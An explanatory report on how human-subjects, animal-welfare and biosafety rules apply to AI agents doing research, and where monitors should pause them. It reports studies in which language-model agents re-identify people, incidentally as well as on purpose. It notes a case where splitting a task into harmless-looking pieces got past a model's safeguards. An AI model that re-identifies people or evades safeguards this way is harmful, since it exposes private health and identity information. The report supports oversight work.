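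Information is identifiable if the investigator knows or could "readily" ascertain whose it is, or if the person's identity is associated with it. The rule does not define "readily ascertainable". According to *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, a legal and technical analysis of brain scans, each IRB interprets the phrase for itself.

Much research data is coded, meaning that a number or symbol has replaced each name and somebody keeps the key. HHS does not count secondary research on coded data as human-subjects research if the investigators cannot readily work out who the people are. For example, the key holder and the investigators may agree that the investigators will never receive the key while those people are alive. This exclusion applies only to data collected for some other purpose, so a researcher who interviews people for a study and then deletes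 their names is still doing human-subjects research.

The University of Pennsylvania is stricter because its definition of "identifiable" includes coded information and specimens. The same file could therefore count as identifiable there but fall outside the rule at another university.

A file's status can also change during a project. HHS says that if an investigator unexpectedly learns who someone in the data is, the work now involves human subjects and needs IRB review unless it is exempt. A person working with a spreadsheet would rarely identify someone by accident, but an agent with web search could do so during an ordinary task.

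### The exemption for secondary research

Much of this work is exempt under a provision numbered 46.104(d)(4). It covers secondary research, the reuse of information or specimens that somebody collected for another purpose. NDSU's *Exemption Category 4*, from North Dakota State University, gives the wording of the first two conditions below, and a form from the University of Oregon (2024) gives most of the third. A project needs to meet only one of the four:

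- the identifiable information or specimens are publicly available;
- the investigator records the information in such a way that nobody can readily work out whose it is, directly or through linked identifiers, and does not contact or re-identify anyone;
- the research only collects and analyses health information, and HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, already regulates that use;
- a federal agency does the research, or somebody does it on the agency's behalf, with information that the government collected for non-research purposes and that federal privacy laws protect.

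This exemption requires neither consent nor limited IRB review, which is required only for four other categories (*Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*). Meeder and Doerr (2025) write in *Our Theater of Anonymity* that the exemption used to cover only existing clinical data but now also covers data that clinics have yet to collect. An agent that reads new hospital records every night could therefore qualify.

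The second condition depends on what the investigator writes down. *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, applies the exemption to researchers who start with identifiable records and extract only what they need, leaving no link to the person. Agents complicate this because their logs normally keep the raw result of every tool call. If an agent reads 500 patient files and saves a table without names, but its log still contains the names, it is hard to argue that the investigator recorded the information without identifiers. The monitor needs that log, so the cleanest solution is to remove the names before the records reach the agent.

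### From forum posts to stored samples

**Scraping a forum.** If anyone can read the posts, the information is probably not private, and collecting it does not make the people who posted it human subjects. Members of a password-protected support group for people with an illness can more reasonably expect privacy. The tool call shows the address and whether the agent logged in, so a monitor can treat a login as a reason to pause.

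**Downloading a controlled-access dataset.** A controlled-access repository releases data only to approved users, often in coded form. The download request shows which dataset the agent is requesting and whose account it is using, but not whether the agent is working on the approved project. The access terms may also change, since NIH (2025), the main US funder of medical research, asked in December for comments on a draft policy for controlled-access data.

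**Querying health records.** The Common Rule uses a medical record as an example of private information, so a monitor should check before the first query. The HIPAA condition may exempt the project. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that HIPAA generally requires each patient's authorisation for research use, or a waiver from an IRB or privacy board, so the agent still needs one of these on file.

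**Inferring a sensitive trait.** In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, a model guessed users' ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The word "generates" in the rule seems to cover such guesses, but they don't fit the definition of "private" well. It mentions behaviour that people thought nobody was recording and information they provided themselves, and a model's guess that a poster has depression is neither. Because the definition uses the word "includes", its list may be incomplete. In 2022 HHS's advisory committee considered when people whose private information is used in AI research are human subjects. A cautious monitor would escalate whenever an agent writes a sensitive trait beside a name or an account.

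**Requesting stored samples.** According to the Congressional Research Service, a specimen or genome sequence without names or other identifiers does not count as readily identifiable. A request for 40 anonymous tumour samples is therefore normally outside the rule, but including hospital numbers would probably bring it inside. HHS once proposed to cover specimens without identifiers too, but according to Meeder and Doerr, it dropped the idea after researchers objected, partly because a consent requirement would have made older collections unusable. The Food and Drug Administration defines "human subject" differently, so a sample for testing a medical device needs a separate check.

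### A join that names somebody

Suppose an agent is studying health and voting. It has a clinic's file with the names removed:

| Postcode | Birth date | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04101 | 3 May 1962 | F | Bipolar disorder |
| 04101 | 19 Nov 1980 | M | Asthma |
| 04103 | 3 May 1962 | F | Hepatitis C |

It also has a public voter list:

| Name | Postcode | Birth date | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
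| Ruth Adler | 04101 | 3 May 1962 | F |
| Tom Reyes | 04103 | 19 Nov 1980 | M |
| Nina Cole | 04101 | 8 Jan 1975 | F |

An agent can create identifiable private information by joining two tables that contain none. Suppose it has a clinic's private file, which lists diagnoses without names, and a public voter list. It joins them on postcode, birth date and sex and gets one match, so the new table links Ruth Adler's name to a diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

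The match is probably right, because few people share all three details. Imagine a postcode with 10,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. The expected number of other residents who share one woman's details is about

10,000 ÷ (80 × 365 × 2) ≈ 0.17,

so the chance that nobody else shares them is about e^(−0.17), or 84 per cent. Latanya Sweeney's estimate for the real US population, which Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, is 87 per cent. If the clinic had given only the year of birth, about 62 other residents would share the woman's details and the join would reveal little.

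The second table would identify her almost as well without names if, for example, it were a salary survey that listed "head teacher, village primary school" beside the same three details.

A monitor that checks each file only when the agent opens it will clear both files, because the trigger is in the joined table. It should check again just before the join, when it can detect which columns the tables share and count the rows with a unique combination of values. Similarly, UMBC's IRB has approved a list of public data sources in advance but asks researchers to contact it if they plan to merge datasets and recognize that merging may make participants easier to identify.

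The secondary-research exemption would probably not cover this join. The diagnosis isn't public, and naming Ruth Adler re-identifies her, which the second condition forbids. Only the HIPAA condition might apply, if HIPAA regulates the agent's use of the clinic's file.

### How well language models re-identify people

Joining tables by hand requires shared columns and someone who thinks to do it, but language models can identify people from ordinary prose. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, handles and links from summaries of what the users had written, then asked an agent with web search to identify each user. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

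These users had not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. Their success rates were far lower when they tried to match the same person's film reviews across different Reddit communities. With the system set so that 90 per cent of its matches were right, it found 3.1 per cent of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

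The newest test, from October 2026, uses a larger group of people whose identities the researchers knew. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews, each based on the public web pages of a real person who had once taken questions on Reddit. They removed direct identifiers and told 15 model configurations to name the person. The best five named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. Three models did so in 15 to 28 per cent without web search, using what they had learned in training. For the six strongest configurations with search, answers the model marked as high-confidence were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time.

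Results on real interviews were lower. Anthropic has published 1,250 anonymised interviews about how people use AI at work, and Wen and Li verified matches for 43 of them, or 3.4 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because nobody outside the company has a list of participants to check against. Scientists who describe their projects are easier to identify. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) identified 6 of 24 such people in the same collection, and Lermen and colleagues reported 9 of 33.

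In all of these tests, the researchers set out to identify people, although they did not always tell the model so. According to Lermen and colleagues, in the study that identified 6 of 24 scientists, splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks got past the model's safeguards. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also tested what happens when the user isn't trying to identify anyone. They gave agents pairs of ten-row tables in which exactly one person appeared in both, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who review products spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the two records in 77 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. The match is easy to find in tables this small, so the rates don't carry over to a hospital database. But they show that an agent can re-identify somebody as a by-product of a task that a monitor would have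 no reason to stop.

The same team repeated a well-known attack on Netflix ratings, in which the attacker has a few of one person's ratings, with errors added, and must find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for a specialised method designed for the task. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the specialised method.

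Telling the agent to protect privacy helps, but less than it appears to from the agent's answers alone. In the business-question test, a privacy instruction cut the linking rate to 7 per cent for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5, though task performance also fell somewhat. Wen and Li examined the searches as well as the answers. Under a privacy instruction, some configurations never gave the right name in their answers, yet the person appeared in their search results for as many as 62 per cent of the interviews. Since the Common Rule covers obtaining identifiable information as well as publishing it, a monitor has to read what the agent retrieved.

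### What "readily" means when the investigator has an agent

The definition depends on what "the investigator" could readily ascertain, so whether a person's identity meets that test can change with the investigator's tools. Twenty years ago, tracing an anonymous interview to a person took a skilled researcher hours, and most IRBs could reasonably conclude that identities were not readily ascertainable. That conclusion is much harder to justify when a search costs a few dollars.

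On a literal reading, any interview transcript that an agent could trace to a person is identifiable, even if nobody tries to trace it. One traceable person is enough for a collection to involve human subjects, because the rule defines a human subject as an individual. If each interview in a collection has a 3.4 per cent chance of being traceable, the chance that a set of 100 contains at least one traceable interview is 1 − 0.966^100, or about 97 per cent. Almost every large file of interviews would then involve human subjects. The clinic's file in the voting study would too, even before it was joined to the voter list, because the list was already available for matching.

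HHS's guidance on coded data suggests a narrower reading. Under that guidance, a binding agreement never to release the key can be enough to treat the data as not identifiable, even though a determined investigator might obtain the key. By analogy, a firm restriction on the agent might also be enough. But HHS also asks whether the investigator could readily identify people "through some other means", and web search is an obvious one.

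A workable compromise is to judge the data together with what the agent can access during that run. *Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data* describes a study that analysed public census records in an environment with no other datasets to link them to. An institution could do the same by switching off an agent's web search and blocking its access to other files while it handles de-identified records. This should work well for a table of ages and diagnoses, but it works less well for interviews, since some models in Wen and Li's test recognised people without searching.

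The Common Rule requires federal agencies to consult experts and re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year, and then at least every four years. They must also assess which technologies can generate identifiable information and publish a list of them. Counting from January 2019, when institutions had to start complying with the revised rule, the agencies should have finished a first round by early 2020 and a second by early 2024.

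The agencies don't seem to have produced a new definition or list. The Congressional Research Service's overview, updated in April 2026, describes their duty and the worry that AI makes re-identification easier, but mentions no result. In *The changing definition of identifiable*, the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences tells researchers that material that isn't identifiable now might become so as technology changes. Until the agencies act, each IRB has to decide for itself whether a language model with web search makes people readily identifiable.

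### Whether public data needs review

Many researchers would say that research on public data doesn't need ethics review. They would argue that anyone may read an open forum, that a journalist can quote it without asking a committee, and that a review would delay the work without protecting anybody from exposure that has already happened. Legally, they are largely right. Most public posts are not private information, and the exemption's first condition covers any that are, because they are publicly available.

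This is a good argument for letting an agent count how often people on an open forum mention a drug, but it is weaker when the agent combines sources. A pseudonymous user's posts and her employer's staff page may both be public, but the fact that she wrote the posts is not public until somebody connects them. Lermen and colleagues argue that the effort needed to make that connection was the main protection for such users, and that it no longer protects them. An agent that makes the connection has produced information that was not publicly available, so the first condition doesn't clearly cover it.

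Ko and colleagues took the cautious course of working under IRB approval for their own study, even though the Netflix ratings and AOL search logs they used had been in circulation since the 2000s. Their agent identified ten people from 40 of the AOL search histories. These people's searches could include health problems, legal disputes and family crises, and the team published none of their names.

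Meeder and Doerr object for a different reason. They think almost all data can now be re-identified, so a test based on identifiability only appears to protect people. But they don't conclude that IRBs should review everything. Some people with rare diseases would accept a loss of privacy to get more research done, and Meeder and Doerr think the affected communities should weigh that choice. They also note that the Common Rule has IRBs consider risks to individuals but not to groups. An agent could use public posts to publish a damaging claim about a small ethnic community without identifying any member, and the definition of a human subject would not prevent this.

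The most useful distinction for a monitor is between reading public data and linking it. An institution could let agents read and summarise open sources freely, but require a determination before an agent matches accounts to people, merges records about individuals or assigns them sensitive traits. This would delay some harmless projects, such as matching scientists' names across two lists of publications. The institution could clear that kind of work as a class, as UMBC does with its list of approved sources.

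## Ordering, handling and experimenting on animals

Whether an agent needs approval for animal research depends on the species, on what the experiment does to the animal and, in the United States, partly on who funds it. The main rules are the US Animal Welfare Act regulations, the US Public Health Service (PHS) Policy, the European Union's Directive 2010/63/EU and the United Kingdom's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act. They cover different animals, so a test that needs a licence in Britain may not need committee review under US federal rules.

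### Two American definitions of "animal"

The Animal Welfare Act regulations define an animal as any live or dead dog, cat, nonhuman primate, guinea pig, hamster, rabbit or other warm-blooded animal used or intended for research or certain other purposes. This excludes fish, frogs and octopuses, which are cold-blooded. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (1977) also excludes research-bred birds, rats (genus *Rattus*) and mice (genus *Mus*), as well as farm animals used for food or in agricultural studies. Congress added the exclusion for these birds, rats and mice to the Act in 2002, and the Agriculture Department's inspection service (APHIS) changed its regulations to match in *Animal Welfare; Definition of Animal* (2004).

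That exclusion probably removes most laboratory mammals. Exact figures are hard to find because no central public system tracks the animals used in all federally funded biomedical research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Animal Use in Federal Biomedical Research*. The regulations still cover deer mice, which belong to a different genus (*Peromyscus*), and house mice caught in the wild.

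An agent's purchase can help trigger these regulations, which apply to any "research facility". The term includes any organisation that uses or intends to use live animals in experiments and either receives federal money for the work or buys or transports live animals in commerce. A software company with no grants and no history of animal research could therefore become a research facility when its agent buys ten guinea pigs for an experiment.

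The PHS Policy covers more species, applying to any live vertebrate used or intended for research, including mice, rats, birds and fish, if a Public Health Service agency such as NIH conducts or supports the work. According to *Laws and Regulations*, from NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, it also applies to organisations that have agreed with NIH to follow it. Under NIH's *Animal Welfare Requirements*, nobody may begin work with live vertebrates or charge its costs to the grant without an IACUC's approval and an Animal Welfare Assurance, the institution's written commitment to the policy.

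The Animal Welfare Act rule in eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, as of July 2026, requires a proposal to give the species and approximate number of animals, the reasons for using them, a complete description of their use, the steps to limit pain, and any method of euthanasia. The principal investigator must also provide, in writing, a description of how she looked for alternatives to any procedure that may cause more than slight or momentary pain and an assurance that the work does not unnecessarily duplicate earlier experiments.

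An agent could do both searches, probably more thoroughly than a busy researcher. It could not give the assurance, because the regulations define a principal investigator as an employee of the facility or another person associated with it, and define a "person" as an individual or a legal entity. The Common Rule is less clear about who can be an investigator.

Under both US regimes, the need for review does not depend on whether a project causes pain. An experiment in which a guinea pig only chooses between two bowls of food still needs IACUC approval. Pain affects what the committee requires, such as anaesthetics and a veterinarian's help with planning.

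The Animal Welfare Act regulations exempt field studies of free-living wild animals that are not invasive, do no harm and do not materially alter the animals' behaviour. An agent that counts owls with a trail camera fits this exemption, but it probably no longer does if it also plays recorded owl calls to see how the birds react.

These rules have changed little recently. APHIS last amended the committee rule in February 2023. NIH's newer notices cover other matters: the disclaimer on OLAW guidance (*Notice of an Update to the OLAW Guidance Disclaimer*, 2025) and how institutions report problems to NIH.

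### The needle threshold in Europe and Britain

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) sets rules that member states put into national law. Its first chapter, *General Provisions*, covers live non-human vertebrates, including larvae that feed independently and foetal mammals in the last third of their development. It also covers live cephalopods, such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and the preamble cites scientific evidence that they can experience pain and distress. Norecopa's *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes*, a Norwegian guide to the legislation, advises readers to also consult a March 2024 amendment.

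Unlike the American rules, the Directive regulates a procedure only if it may cause pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm at least equal to that of inserting a needle in line with good veterinary practice. Britain's amended *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* has used the same threshold since January 2013. The experiment with the guinea pig and two bowls of food would therefore probably need an IACUC's approval in the United States but no licence in Britain.

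An injection meets the British threshold, but the American definition of a "painful procedure" covers only procedures that cause more pain than injections or other minor procedures do.

Anaesthetising the animals so that they feel nothing does not take a procedure in an agent's plan below the British threshold, because the Act disregards anaesthetics when assessing pain. Giving an anaesthetic for a scientific procedure is itself a regulated procedure. The Act also covers a series of procedures that together may reach the threshold, even if each one alone would not.

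The Act does not cover ordinary husbandry or non-experimental veterinary care. Killing an animal for research needs a licence under it only if the killing happens at a licensed place and by a method the law does not list as appropriate for that kind of animal.

The University of Nottingham's *Legislation* describes a system, enforced by the Home Office, that requires separate licences for the establishment, the programme of work and the person who carries out the procedures. According to the legal database Ecolex, a project licence specifies the procedures, kinds of animal and places it authorises. Software could hardly hold the personal licence, so if an agent chooses a dose, a licensed person must still be responsible for giving it.

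In the EU, authorising a project includes an impartial evaluation that weighs the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits. The preamble says that one group authorisation could cover several generic projects that use established testing methods, which might suit an agent that runs the same test on many compounds. The preamble also calls for a ban on procedures that cause severe pain that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, so a monitor should by default stop any plan that includes one.

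### What an order shows

None of the agents described earlier bought or handled an animal, so the examples below are hypothetical.

When an agent orders live animals, the species is usually easy to detect. Suppliers sell each laboratory strain as a separate product, so an order for 40 mice normally identifies the strain, and often the sex, age and delivery date. A specialist supplier's name is good evidence that the mice were bred for research. A free-text request identifies the species less reliably, because "40 mice" from a wildlife trapper could mean deer mice.

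The order shows much less about pain, because pain depends mostly on what the laboratory does after delivery. It may not identify the funder either. An account code can help if the monitor has access to the grant files, but a laboratory may buy mice from a general account and use them on a federal grant a month later. Developmental stage depends on the date of use. Fertilised zebrafish eggs that arrive on a Monday can count as animals under the PHS Policy by Thursday without another purchase.

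For NIH-funded work, a monitor should check for approval before the purchase, because the grant cannot pay for unapproved animal work. Early checks also make sense for other work, since live mice are harder to return than ordinary supplies. The monitor should block a few purchases outright. For example, NIH funds may not be used to buy dogs or cats from Class B dealers, whose business includes buying and reselling animals, and no IACUC can waive that rule.

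An agent may commission an animal test from a contract laboratory without ordering any animals. It might choose "14-day toxicity, oral" from a menu in which only a product code indicates the species. The monitor can read the duration and route and look up the code, but these don't show whether a committee has approved the test. NIH holds the grant recipient accountable for its partners' animal work. Every site that works with live vertebrates must have an Assurance, and a US recipient that uses a foreign site still needs IACUC approval. OLAW publishes a list of organisations with Assurances, so software could check whether the laboratory has one. But an Assurance covers an institution, so this check would not establish that anyone had approved the specific test.

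Whether a tissue request needs approval depends on how the supplier gets the tissue. According to archived OLAW guidance, the PHS Policy covers dead animals or their parts only if somebody kills the animals to obtain the tissue or treats them for the project beforehand. An agent needs no IACUC approval under the policy to request three mouse livers that are already in a freezer, but it does need approval to request livers from three mice that have received a drug for five days. A request for "fresh liver, collected Tuesday" is ambiguous, because the supplier might kill a mouse to fill the order or use one killed for another study.

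The words "live or dead" in the Animal Welfare Act's definition of an animal cause confusion. Florida State University's *Applicability of the Animal Welfare Act and PHS Policy to Dead Animals* notes that the regulations define a research facility by its use of live animals, and concludes that federal rules do not cover dead animals in research facilities.

### Doses, cages and recordings

A command that sets a dose normally includes the compound, the amount and the route. A subcutaneous dose requires a needle, which is enough to meet the British threshold if the Act protects the animal. If the drug goes into food, any harm depends on the drug, and with a new compound that harm may be unknown. Since the British and European rules cover procedures that *may* cause enough pain or harm, a monitor should treat missing safety data as a reason to escalate.

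Automated cages are harder to monitor because harm can build up over many commands that each look harmless. Suppose an agent trains a thirsty mouse by giving it 0.05 ml of water for each correct choice, and makes the task harder whenever the mouse succeeds. On Monday the mouse makes 60 correct choices and drinks 3 ml. By Friday the task is so hard that the mouse makes only ten correct choices and drinks 0.5 ml.

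The agent never sent a command to withhold water, so a monitor that checked each command separately would miss the problem. To detect it, a monitor would have to add up the water the mouse received each day and compare the total with a minimum a veterinarian had set. It would also need the facility's records to identify the species in the cage, and the agent's plan to determine whether a change was part of an experiment or ordinary care.

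An agent that analyses existing videos of mice does nothing to a live animal, so none of the four regimes appears to require approval. In research on people, however, opening an old file can be enough to make someone a human subject. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Research Guidelines* exempt even some new observation of wild, zoo and rescue animals, if it involves no handling, potential harm or material change in behaviour. A monitor should check again if the agent asks for new recordings or starts using live video to decide which mouse gets an electric shock.

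### The same drug in three species

Suppose an agent commissions the same test of a new sedative in 40 purpose-bred laboratory mice, 200 zebrafish larvae and six adult octopuses. The laboratory will inject the mice and octopuses and dissolve the drug in the larvae's water. The larvae will be four days old, and the laboratory will kill them humanely the same day.

| Rules | Purpose-bred mice | Four-day-old zebrafish larvae | Octopuses |
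|---|---|---|---|
| US Animal Welfare Act regulations | Not covered: bred for research | Not covered: cold-blooded | Not covered: cold-blooded |
| PHS Policy, if PHS money supports the test | IACUC approval | IACUC approval: already hatched | Not covered: invertebrates |
| EU Directive | Project authorisation: injection meets the threshold | Probably not covered: not yet feeding independently | Project authorisation: injection meets the threshold |
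| UK Act | Licences: injection meets the threshold | Probably not covered: not yet feeding independently | Licences: injection meets the threshold |

The Animal Welfare Act regulations cover none of the three tests. If a private company pays for everything and uses an American laboratory, neither US regime is likely to require IACUC review, although the laboratory's own policy may. If the tests used guinea pigs instead of mice, the Animal Welfare Act regulations would require review even without federal money.

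Whether work on zebrafish larvae needs approval depends on their age, and a few days or even hours can matter. The PHS Policy applies to zebrafish once they hatch, which UCLA puts at roughly 72 hours after fertilisation. UCLA requires approval for work after day three, while Montana State University requires a protocol from day four. A larva at 80 hours therefore seems to need approval at UCLA but not at Montana State. Montana State requires a protocol for larvae four to seven days old even though it considers that they do not feel pain or distress.

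In Britain, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects a fish once it can feed independently. Laboratories commonly put this at about five days after fertilisation for zebrafish kept at normal temperatures. But the Act could also apply to a drug given on day four if the laboratory keeps the larvae alive until day seven and the drug is likely to cause enough suffering after they reach the protected stage. The monitor cannot tell from an order for "zebrafish larvae" whether the Act applies, so it needs the time of fertilisation, the time of each dose and the planned time of death.

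The regimes differ on the octopuses because they treat invertebrates differently. According to Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus*, Britain protected the common octopus in 1993 and extended protection to all living cephalopods in 2013. In the United States, the PHS Policy does not cover cephalopods, but OLAW expects institutions to follow general principles of humane care for them. OLAW asked for comments on more specific guidance in 2023, but its page on cephalopods still describes the final text as forthcoming. Commenting on a separate OLAW proposal, FASEB (2023), a federation of biology societies, argued that any exemption for invertebrate research should depend on how invasive the study is and on the local IACUC's judgement.

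An institution could reasonably hold every order that involves a live vertebrate or cephalopod, whatever the local law requires. If an agent places 2,000 orders a year and 12 involve such animals, somebody has to answer questions about the funder, the animals' age at use and the likely pain for each of those 12. The institution would need a separate check for animals it already keeps, because an agent can start an experiment on them with a dose or a cage command, without placing an order.

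## Genetic engineering work that needs a biosafety committee

Buying synthetic DNA does not usually require a committee's approval, but the experiment that follows may, because US rules on genetic engineering depend on what a laboratory does with the DNA. NIH sets those rules in its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (current version April 2024), and each institution's biosafety committee (IBC) applies them.

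The Guidelines cover all such research conducted at or sponsored by an institution that has any NIH support for work of this kind, regardless of who funds the particular project. A privately funded yeast experiment falls under the Guidelines if the university has one NIH grant for gene editing, while the same experiment at a start-up with no NIH money does not, although another law or the start-up's own policy may require review. This makes the funding element easier to check than it is for research on people, because a monitor only needs to know whether the institution has such support, which seldom changes, and doesn't need to check individual grant files.

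If even one privately funded project breaks the rules, NIH may suspend or end its funding for the institution's other recombinant work, or require NIH approval for every recombinant project there.

### Sorting an experiment into a class

The Guidelines sort experiments into six classes (Sections III-A to III-F). The rules for most classes depend on "initiation", which NIH defines as introducing the molecules into organisms, cells or viruses.

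| Section | Typical work | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microorganism a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could weaken the control of disease | The NIH Director and the IBC approve before initiation, after at least 15 days of public comment |
| III-B | Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC approve before initiation |
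| III-C | Transferring the molecules into human research participants | The IBC and every other responsible authority approve before initiation |
| III-D | Work with disease-causing agents, much work with whole animals, cultures of more than 10 litres | The IBC approves before initiation |
| III-E | Covered work that fits no other class | The investigator files a registration when the work starts, and the IBC reviews it afterwards |
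| III-F | Molecules outside cells, and other exempt categories | Nobody has to register the work |

Software should not check these classes in alphabetical order. If an experiment fits III-A, III-B or III-C as well as another class, the stricter rules of those three sections apply. If it fits both III-F and either III-D or III-E, it is exempt. The correct order is therefore

A, B or C → F → D → E,

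where an experiment stops at the first class it fits and III-E takes whatever remains. A program that tested D before F would hold up exempt experiments.

III-D and III-E also differ in when work may start, although both use the same registration document. Under III-E the laboratory may start as soon as the principal investigator files the document, but under III-D it has to wait for the committee's approval. The investigator signs the document and states in it the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the hosts and vectors (plasmids or viruses that carry the DNA into a cell), any protein the cells will make from a foreign gene, and the containment conditions.

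A monitor has to establish an experiment's class before checking for the required record. Requiring an approval number for every experiment would raise a false alarm each time an agent began properly registered III-E work, while III-D work could start before approval if any filed registration were enough.

The investigator usually makes that first classification without the committee. Exempt work needs no registration, and the committee sees III-E work only once it has begun, so an error can go unnoticed until the experiment is under way or finished. As with exempt studies of people, it is better if the investigator does not decide alone. When an agent classifies an experiment as exempt or III-E, an institution could require it to send the biosafety office a short notice with its reasons. This would take very little effort and would give someone a chance to object.

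### One gene in six experiments

Laboratories use the gene for green fluorescent protein, which makes cells glow, as a harmless marker. Suppose an agent at an NIH-supported university orders this gene for one of six experiments.

| What the laboratory does with the gene | Class | Biosafety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the protein in a mixture that contains no living cells | III-F | None |
| Puts it into a bacterial strain on NIH's exempt list and grows one litre | III-F | None |
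| Grows 12 litres of that strain | III-D | IBC approval first |
| Puts it into a harmless bacterium that is not on the list | III-E | Registration at the start |
| Puts it into a bacterium that causes treatable human disease | III-D | IBC approval first |
| Makes transgenic mice that need only the lowest level of containment | III-E | Registration at the start |

The purchase order could be identical in all six cases. Using the mice may also require IACUC approval, which the biosafety registration does not replace.

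A monitor should record the reason for an exemption, because the reason determines whether the exemption still applies when a culture grows from one litre to 12. NIH's list of exempt hosts and vectors excludes large-scale work, so a culture exempt under that list loses its exemption at 12 litres. Some other exemptions have no volume limit. Bacterial DNA that stays in the species it came from, for instance, appears to remain exempt at any volume.

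### European contained-use classes

European law puts more emphasis on the premises where the work is done, and its requirements don't depend on funding. Directive 2009/41/EC governs the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, which include viruses and cultured animal and plant cells but not whole animals or plants. The organisation responsible for the work assesses its risk, assigns it to one of four classes and notifies a national authority.

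| Class | Risk | When the work may start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Without a further notice, once the organisation has notified the authority of the premises |
| 2 | Low | Immediately after notification, if the premises already have clearance for class 2 or higher; otherwise after 45 days, unless the authority objects or agrees to an earlier start |
| 3 | Moderate | After the authority's written consent |
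| 4 | High | After the authority's written consent |

The authority has 90 days to decide on class 3 and 4 work, or 45 days if the premises already have clearance for the same or a higher class.

In Europe, as in the United States, some work needs consent and some needs only a notice. But in Europe the requirements can differ between two laboratories planning the same experiment. A class 2 project could start immediately in a building where such work has been notified before, but have to wait more than six weeks in a building where it hasn't. The agent's protocol would not show which case applies, so a monitor needs the notification records for the premises.

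In doubtful cases, the Directive also requires the organisation to apply the more stringent protective measures unless it has enough evidence, accepted by the authority, to justify weaker ones. Monitors could sensibly follow the same rule when a plan seems to fit two classes.

### NIH's planned replacement

The American classes may soon change. NIH began the revision in September 2025 and, after six regional listening sessions and more than 200 comments, issued a draft policy on August 19, 2026, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The public can comment until October 19. NIH planned to issue a final version in fall 2026, according to slides from a February session, *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026).

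NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains the full draft policy, which would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. Even if that happened the day after comments close, the current Guidelines would apply until April 2027. An agent that starts work this winter should follow the current classes.

The draft has three classes, and all of them require approval before the work starts:

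- NIH and the IBC approve work with new or emerging agents that have no established containment level, and first requests to use weaker containment for the more dangerous pathogens;
- the full IBC approves most other work with serious pathogens and genetically modified organisms;
- one IBC member, or a small group of them, may approve lower-risk work on the committee's behalf.

The policy would remove the route that lets an investigator file a form and begin at once. This would simplify a monitor's job, since it could check whether someone had approved the work in every case within the policy's scope. According to the comparison of old and new rules in NIH (2026), the policy would add unmodified agents that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that spread), and would drop genetically modified plants. It would also apply to privately funded work at any institution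 that receives NIH funding of any kind. The current rules apply to such work only if the institution receives NIH support for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research.

Parts of the draft would be hard to turn into software. It covers only research with a "known or potential risk to human health", yet the work it lists as needing approval includes modified agents from Risk Group 1, the group of agents that do not cause disease in healthy adults. It is unclear whether harmless bacteria that glow green would count as a potential risk, and NIH would need to clarify this before anyone could write a reliable check.

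The draft's list of definitions also omits "initiation". The principal investigator would have to ensure that nobody conducts covered research before approval, but the draft doesn't define when research begins. Under the current Guidelines, a monitor can look for the step that puts DNA into a cell.

The draft defines a "novel agent" as a deliberately designed organism that does not exist in nature. One of its examples is an organism that synthetic biology produces "in conjunction with artificial intelligence". Such an organism would need NIH's approval as well as the IBC's if it had no official containment recommendation. The missing recommendation triggers this requirement, so the same organism designed without AI would need the same approvals.

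Missed triggers would also become more visible, because institutions would have to notify NIH promptly of any failure to obtain IBC approval, whatever the biosafety level, and post the incident report on a public website.

### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

Language models already direct laboratory work that comes close to falling under these rules. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* announced a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The two companies connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated cloud laboratory, which users operate remotely through software. The model proposed experiments, the machines ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones.

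R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments over six months with minimal human intervention. It made the test product, a version of green fluorescent protein, for $422 per gram. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the cost per gram fell by 40 per cent from the previous best and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27 per cent. The system also interpreted data and generated new hypotheses.

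The most important detail for a biosafety committee is that the reactions contained no living cells. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* explains that the method takes the protein-making machinery out of cells and runs it in a controlled mixture. Under the current NIH Guidelines, the reactions themselves would be exempt because the DNA has not entered an organism, cell or virus. The European Directive probably wouldn't cover them either, because the mixture is not a micro-organism. If a laboratory first engineers bacteria to supply the machinery, or grows copies of the gene inside bacteria, it has to classify that step separately.

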